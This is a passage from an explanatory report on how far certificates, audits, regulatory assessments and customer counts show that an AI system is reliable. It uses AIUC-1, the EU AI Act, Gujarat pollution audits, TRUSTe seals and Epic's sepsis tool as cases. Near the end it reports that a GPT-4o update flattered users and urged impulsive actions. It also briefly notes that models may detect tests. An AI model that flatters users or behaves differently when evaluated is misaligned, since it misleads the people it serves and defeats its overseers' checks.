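Some of the evidence behind a third party's certificate still comes from developers. AIUC-1 mainly calls for the results of the model developer's own tests as evidence on misuse in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other safeguards are optional, so a company can hold the certificate without a system that flags high-risk answers for a person to review. The county might have assumed that any certified assistant would have one.

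When a company changes its agent, AIUC-1 relies first on the company's own procedures. The company must define which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a substantial change to the agent's instructions or a shift of about 10% in its test scores, and must test those changes before putting them into use. The next outside test could be up to three months away, which is a long time for software but much shorter than the year that may pass between ISO/IEC 42001 visits. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor chooses which agent to submit and which of its tools and data the audit covers, so a scope line that mentions only "the agent" is too vague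 to rely on.

Zeltser's more serious objection is about incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money, which gives it a reason to be strict. That reply is weaker if another insurer bears the losses, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes AIUC as earning commission on a partner insurer's policies. AIUC also helps companies prepare for tests that it will run, which the general rules for management-system certifiers would not allow.

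The test results can still be useful despite these conflicts. If AIUC publishes its methods and an agent's failure rates, a buyer can judge them like any other score. A certificate alone is harder to judge because it depends on AIUC's decision that the results were good enough.

AIUC is more cautious about what a certificate shows than BSI, one of the firms that audit for it. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI tells companies that certification will help them show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". In its consultation response, AIUC distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows conformity with stated criteria, from an assessment of whether controls work in a particular organisation's set-up. It says neither guarantees safety. It also warns that if many institutions rely on a few assurance providers or test methods, they may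 all become falsely confident at the same time.

### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined to offer AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, which many corporate buyers already request from software suppliers. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call the combined offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

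A public comment to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, describes a SOC 2 examination as a report on a service company's controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. An accountant gives an opinion on the controls instead of issuing a certificate. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. A type 2 report describes the accountant's tests and any failures, so it gives a buyer much more detail than a one-page certificate. The criteria may soon change, because the AICPA opened a consultation on them in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

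SOC 2 doesn't test how a model behaves, set a pass mark for its answers or require a new examination when the model changes. In the joint offering, AIUC-1 supplies the tests of behaviour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing a promising step but warns that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells both services, so she has a commercial reason to favour the combination. For the county, a SOC 2 report could provide useful evidence about who can see claimants' records, but not about whether the assistant states the rules on housing support correctly.

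### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they can be sold. Most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk will need only an assessment by the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name), without approval from an outside body.

An outside assessor under the Act is called a notified body, because a national authority checks its competence and notifies the European Commission of it. Article 43 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, determines when a provider has to use one:

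| Kind of high-risk system | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Systems on the Act's list for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| Listed biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider chooses |
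| Listed biometric systems where those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, as part of the product's assessment |

Essential services include public benefits. If the county were in the EU and used AI to evaluate people's eligibility for support, the system would probably be high-risk, and the vendor would assess it without any outside check. An assistant that only answers general questions might not be high-risk, and the vendor would also be the first to judge whether it was.

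A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality-management arrangements, examines its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is a declaration, not a certification, because no third party is involved. The CE mark looks the same whether or not a notified body took part, but the body's identification number follows it if one did, so a buyer who sees no number can assume that the provider assessed itself.

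A provider that assesses itself and signs a false declaration can face penalties, and regulators can demand its documents. The declaration is therefore better evidence than an unsupported marketing claim, although its value depends partly on how likely the provider thinks it is to be checked.

### Harmonised standards and the new dates

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. These are European standards that the Commission requests from official standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that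 doesn't use it must show in some other way that its system complies.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption by itself. It applies to an organisation's management, while most of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a particular system.

The standards are late, and the EU has postponed the duties that depend on them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to National Law Review. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay will give the standards committee time to publish its standards, which providers were still waiting for in July.

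Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the duty to put a high-risk system through conformity assessment before selling it. A vendor that advertises a system as "AI Act certified" in December 2026 is therefore claiming to have met duties that do not apply yet. Even once they do, the standard procedure for most listed uses will produce only the provider's own declaration, not a certificate.

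The state of the standards also affects who assesses a system. If the harmonised standards for biometric systems are not ready by December 2027, providers of those systems will have to use a notified body unless the Commission issues its own specifications. Providers of employment or benefits systems would still assess their own systems if standards were missing, but with less guidance.

The amendment also changed how the Act relates to product law. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and that the Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission may also limit the Act's application where another law already has similar requirements for AI. A buyer of AI in a physical product should therefore check the law for that product as well as the AI Act.

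### Tests and updates under the Act

The Act requires tests of a system's behaviour, but the provider normally runs them. Before testing, the provider must choose measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and it must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. There is no common pass mark, so a provider of benefits software could in principle set a threshold of 90% correct decisions and meet it. The county would then have to ask what happens to the one in ten claimants who get a wrong decision, and whether 90% was an appropriate target.

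A notified body has more power to question such a choice. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. Its certificates last up to four years for systems on the Act's list and up to five for AI in regulated products. It can suspend or withdraw a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance so that they don't require a new assessment. This avoids a full assessment after every small correction, but the provider of a self-assessed system is usually the first to decide whether an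 update is substantial. The county can rely less on that decision if its contract requires the vendor to report every change of model.

### What process evidence can and cannot reach

Much of the evidence behind these schemes concerns procedures. Such evidence can cover important practices that questioning an assistant would not reveal. Even a thorough test of the benefits assistant would not show whether the vendor deletes claimants' records on time, who can alter the assistant's instructions, or whether anyone would warn the county after finding that the assistant had given out wrong deadlines. An auditor can check all of these. AIUC-1, for example, requires a company to name the people responsible for dealing with harmful answers and to plan how to tell customers about such answers.

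A working approval process also applies to every later update, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested. This matters most for rare harms. Even a very long run of prompts without a failure is weak evidence against them, so the vendor's ability to notice and correct failures after release becomes more important.

The main objection is that a company can use a good procedure to pursue a poor goal. The Certification Working Group found that early drafts of management and governance standards for AI focused on how organisations make decisions and did not make clear whether those decisions should serve safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. Its experts argue that governments should set the objectives, because standards committees lack the authority to decide what society wants from AI. Suppose the benefits vendor's main goal is to reduce the time staff spend on each claim.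 It could measure that time carefully, review it every quarter and reduce it every year while claimants received more wrong answers.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues add an argument from the economist George Akerlof's work on the "market for lemons". When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones sold with the same claims, they discount all the claims equally, and vendors that spend more on quality get no reward for it. A certificate is supposed to solve this problem, but it can only do so if it is much harder for careless vendors to get than for careful ones. In an invented example, if 90% of careful vendors and 60% of careless ones could obtain a certificate, holding it would raise the odds that a vendor is careful by a factor of only 1.5. If only 10% of careless vendors could obtain it, the factor would be 9. The schemes' own documents can't show which case is closer to the truth,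 because that depends on how often auditors refuse or withdraw certificates and on how certified products later perform.

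## How reliable have audits and certificates been?

Most AI certificates are too new for anyone to have checked whether careful vendors get them more often than careless ones. In some older fields, researchers have been able to check auditors' work by repeating their measurements. The best of these studies is about factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

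In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered the state's dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took air and water samples and sent a report to the state regulator. Safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed a false report.

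Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, got four changes to their audits, while the others stayed under the old rules:

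- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

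Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, including 73% with readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were over the limit.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from recruiting more honest firms.

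The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how strong a favourable report was as evidence, assuming that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
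| Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | 1.5 | 7.1 |

A favourable audit report multiplied the odds that a pollution reading was really within the limit by only 1.5 under the old rules, compared with about 7 under the new ones. The auditors had the same qualifications and measured the same pollutants under both sets of rules.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution had also fallen, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, such as those plants' records of past violations.

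The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them.

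### Which parts carry over to AI

Because each plant in the reformed group got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Some weaker evidence supports accuracy pay, since reported pollution jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get work. A government that copied only the central fund for AI audits would have no grounds to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

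Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would be fairly easy to copy. A regulator could charge developers a fee and pick the auditor from an approved list. The list would be short at first because few people can evaluate advanced models. Each new auditor would also need time to learn the developer's systems, and for complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

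Back-checks are harder to copy for AI systems. In Gujarat, the engineers used the same standard methods as the auditors, at the same outlet or chimney, typically about ten days later. A back-check on an AI system needs the same version, settings and tools, and an agreed way of scoring the answers. That is practical for the 520 prompts in the benefits case, but much less so for an auditor's judgement that a company has thought about enough of its risks, because no second measurement exists to compare it with.

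Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters properly for the day. A model that detects a test presents a similar problem, and a back-check that it can also detect might repeat the auditor's mistake.

### Why careless vendors may want certificates more

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but most AI certificates are voluntary, so their value also depends on who applies. Adverse selection occurs when the people most drawn to an offer are those the other side least wants, as when bad drivers buy the most insurance. A vendor with a doubtful product may have more to gain from a certificate than one with a good reputation.

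Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for this among websites. In the 2000s, many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter entry requirements.

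| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.45. If a visitor knew nothing else about a site, seeing the seal should have more than doubled their estimate of the odds that it was untrustworthy.

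A ratio below 1 doesn't require the certifier to prefer bad applicants. The ratio is the product of two others:

likelihood ratio = (share of good vendors that apply / share of bad vendors that apply) × (share of good applicants that pass / share of bad applicants that pass)

In the earlier example, where 90% of careful vendors and 60% of careless ones could pass, the second part is 90/60, or 1.5. If careless vendors are also twice as likely to apply, the first part is 0.5 and the certificate's likelihood ratio is 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75. Holding the certificate then makes a vendor slightly less likely to be careful, even though careful vendors are more likely to pass the audit.

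TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so its screening probably did little to keep out untrustworthy sites. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members also seems to have grown. Judging past members by their later behaviour, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 61 that held the seal in July 1998, but 3.4% among the 1,554 that held it in January 2006.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. That failure rate doesn't rebut Edelman's finding, which covers only sites that were certified. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site sent or what its programs did, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman accepts that the criteria differ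 but argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers could easily read an AI management-system certificate in the same way.

The BBBOnLine seal did better, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Only three sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, so the difference could be chance. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The result still suggests that stricter checks like these can outweigh adverse selection.

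Nobody can yet assume that AI certificates resemble either seal. A comparable study would need a list of certified and uncertified AI products, and a measure of their behavior that is independent of the vendors and certifiers.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has something close to such a measure, because makers have to recall faulty devices and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public record of the recalls. The FDA authorises devices itself, so its decision isn't a certificate, but hospitals may rely on it in much the same way. Nearly all AI devices have entered the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require makers to test them on patients first.

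Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices overall.

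The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

The study doesn't establish that validation prevented recalls. A maker that validates its product may be more careful in other ways, and some makers may have done tests that the summaries left out. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly, but more hospitals may also use these companies' devices, which would give people more chances to find faults. The analysis left out software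 updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it could have missed dangerous errors that companies fixed quietly.

Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that a spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The department did not offer different numbers in that reply.

An estimated 91.8% of authorised devices had not been recalled after five years. A hospital choosing between two authorised devices has good reason to ask more questions if one lacks validation, but it can't reliably predict from this alone that the device will fail.

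### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates AI software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

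The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

Few employers have published audit reports. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the law, found 13 different reports. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had published one, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants.

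These figures can't give a rate of compliance, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer whose tool gives embarrassing results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it. Compulsory audits are meant to prevent adverse selection, but this discretion could allow it.

About 83% of the published audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the results a great deal. Suppose a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving the women an impact ratio of 0.9, and the employer didn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/150 and their impact ratio 0.6. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below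 0.8. They acknowledge that missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

An employer could also publish an audit that contained little or no data from its own hiring, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Where there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, and some used a random-number generator to produce applicants' scores. Scores produced this way can't show how the tool treats real candidates. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

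The city did little to catch these problems. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a review of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential ones in the same set. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, but its hotline misrouted 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

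The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations and promised better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The law has still been useful in one way. It makes employers publish their results, so outsiders could find the missing data and invented scores, which they could not have done if a certificate had kept the evidence private.

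### The allegations against Delve

Local Law 144 allowed weak audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer made the more serious accusation that the start-up Delve had helped to fabricate audits. Delve sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO 27001, an information security standard. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence, skipped major requirements and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks.

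Delve disputes the claims. According to Inc., a business magazine, the company says that its customers' reports resemble one another because they follow standard industry templates. Templates could reasonably explain similar wording, but not conclusions written before an auditor had seen the evidence. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that leaked draft reports contained such conclusions, but Captain Compliance works in the same industry and its account draws on the anonymous writer's material. Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, have announced that they are moving to other providers, though a company might leave simply to reassure its own customers, whether or not the allegations are true.

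The allegations concern security reports, which many AI vendors offer to buyers. Customers reportedly paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included several certifications. Software can make evidence cheaper to collect, so a low price does not prove fraud, but in Gujarat a price below the cost of the work was an early sign of invented readings. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may themselves face liability. If the benefits vendor offered the county a SOC 2 report, the county could ask the audit firm directly what it tested, when and on which systems.

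### Paying and checking the assessor

An assessor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies themselves paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. There are several other ways to pay for an assessment, none without problems:

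| Who pays | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The company under assessment, which also chooses the assessor | Gujarat's old rules and most AI certificates | Lenient assessors win more work |
| The same company, but in advance | A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit-rating agencies | The company can still go elsewhere next time |
| People who rely on the result | Credit ratings that investors buy | Others can benefit without paying, so there may be too little money for thorough work |
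| A central fund, with a regulator or other outsider choosing the assessor | Gujarat's new rules | Assessors and back-checkers may start to collude |
| The assessor's own funders | METR's work at Anthropic | The company still controls access |

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both charged the sites they certified, up to about $8,000 and $7,000 a year, but BBBOnLine checked its applicants more thoroughly and seems to have had better results. Who pays the certifier therefore doesn't fully explain how reliable its certificates are. A buyer who can't change who pays can still ask whether anyone repeats a sample of the assessor's work.

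Back-checks also make it riskier for an assessor to cheat. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment, but that threat had little effect while nobody was checking whether their readings were accurate. An accreditation body that can withdraw a certifier's accreditation has the same problem if it mostly reads the certifier's paperwork.

Outsiders can also judge a scheme by the failures it publishes. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a member to change its practices. A low failure rate could mean that every member behaves well, so it is most informative alongside an independent measure. In Gujarat, for example, auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, when the true figure was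 59%.

Stricter schemes cost more and may attract fewer applicants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from the value of cleaner air and water. BBBOnLine's voluntary privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and eventually closed to new applicants. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law required plants to submit an audit, although about 30% failed to do so in each year of the experiment.

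## Does wide adoption show that a system is good?

The benefits vendor's file also records 400 customers. Customers spend their own money and have to live with the product, so their choices could be better evidence than the opinion of an auditor the vendor hired. That depends on how freely they chose and what they could see at the time.

### What a customer count leaves out

Suppose any office can run a short trial of the assistant that gives the right result 70% of the time. A good assistant passes 70% of trials and a bad one passes 30%, so each pass multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If ten offices run separate trials and all ten buy the assistant, the odds rise nearly 4,800-fold.

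But the vendor's count leaves out the offices that tried the assistant and turned it down. A bad assistant would gain 400 customers from about 1,330 trials, and the vendor has no reason to mention the 930 offices that declined.

Copying can also make a long customer list very weak evidence that a system is good. Suppose the first two offices get good trial results and buy. A third office gets a bad result, but it can work out that the first two got good ones, so it sensibly buys too. Every later office reasons the same way, whatever its own trial shows. Economists call this an information cascade. The 400 purchases then provide only as much evidence as two trials. That evidence raises the odds that the assistant is good 5.4-fold, but a bad assistant would pass both trials 9% of the time.

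Buyers who decide for themselves can judge a system only by what they can see. A county would soon notice if an assistant kept crashing, but it might never notice if the assistant talked some claimants out of applying, because those people don't appear in its records. The claimants also aren't the buyer, so the county could save staff time while claimants lost money. A county that found a fault might keep the assistant anyway if it came free with other software, or if switching meant moving every case file.

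### The Epic sepsis model

Most of these problems affected a tool for detecting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, built the tool to score each patient's risk several times an hour and alert staff when the score is high. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017. The tool did not need FDA review before they adopted it.

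Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 from their own test on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the missed patients still got antibiotics in time, so about 680 got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

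The two AUC figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when clinicians intervened. Singh doesn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he says its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

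Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical, said they had chosen a low alert threshold, and argued that each hospital needs to tune the tool. Epic also pointed out that the tool would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same 183 patients as evidence against the tool, because they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. For each of these patients, staff would have had to deal with alerts in about 38 hospital stays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time an alert takes and what it takes staff away from.

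The threshold seems reasonable. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was within Epic's recommended range and that the Michigan hospital used it for its real alerts.

Kamran and colleagues also found a possible reason for staff to overrate the tool. They scored it on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis, it was 0.62. When they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the tool's accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics looks like a success to a nurse, but it comes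 too late to help.

### How many decisions 731 hospitals made

Hospitals also don't choose this kind of AI entirely on its merits. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 90% of hospitals with the leading supplier's records software used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Large and wealthy hospitals are more likely to adopt AI, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that customers of Epic, the leading supplier, were still about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from their records supplier.

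Hospitals may adopt the AI built into their records system because it is easier to use than a competitor's, not just because it is already there. But a hospital that chose Epic's records system and then switched on Epic's sepsis tool did not compare sepsis tools, so its choice is weak evidence of how well that tool works.

Many hospitals don't choose a system separately, because they belong to a chain. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using a newer version of the sepsis tool, but they belonged to only 95 organisations. If each organisation decided centrally, there were 95 decisions, and some organisations may have copied others.

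Buyers do seem to check more than this history suggests. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models in 2024, and the share that had evaluated all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% in a year. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed replied. Still, a customer that has checked the tool on its own patients is a much better reference than one that hasn't, and a buyer can ask whether it has.

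### What has changed since 2021

The results above apply to the original tool. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out. Epic released the new version in 2022, and it uses the current international definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It beat the original at every site, and this time the developer's own figures held up:

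| Version | Who measured it | What they counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic | Cases from billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Original | University of Michigan | Predictions before sepsis | 0.63 |
| Original | Kamran and colleagues | Predictions before staff acted | 0.47 |
| New | Epic | Three internal test sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| New | Wong and colleagues | Highest score before sepsis, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
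| New | Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* | Every prediction, one hospital network | 0.62 |

The last row is much lower mainly because Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction separately. When they used each patient's highest score instead, as most studies do, they got 0.86. Scoring each prediction is closer to what staff experience, and it showed about 24 false alerts for every true one. Their hospitals had also not tuned the tool to local patients, while all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had. Neither study tested whether the tool saves lives.

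Even with tuning, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems. A hospital that bought the same system as a neighbour and copied its settings could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Organisations have been slow to switch. More than 100 were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better one.

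### The GPT-4o update

Hospital staff often couldn't tell whether the sepsis tool had helped. ChatGPT's users could read its replies in full, but their ratings were still misleading.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

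Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test scores and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

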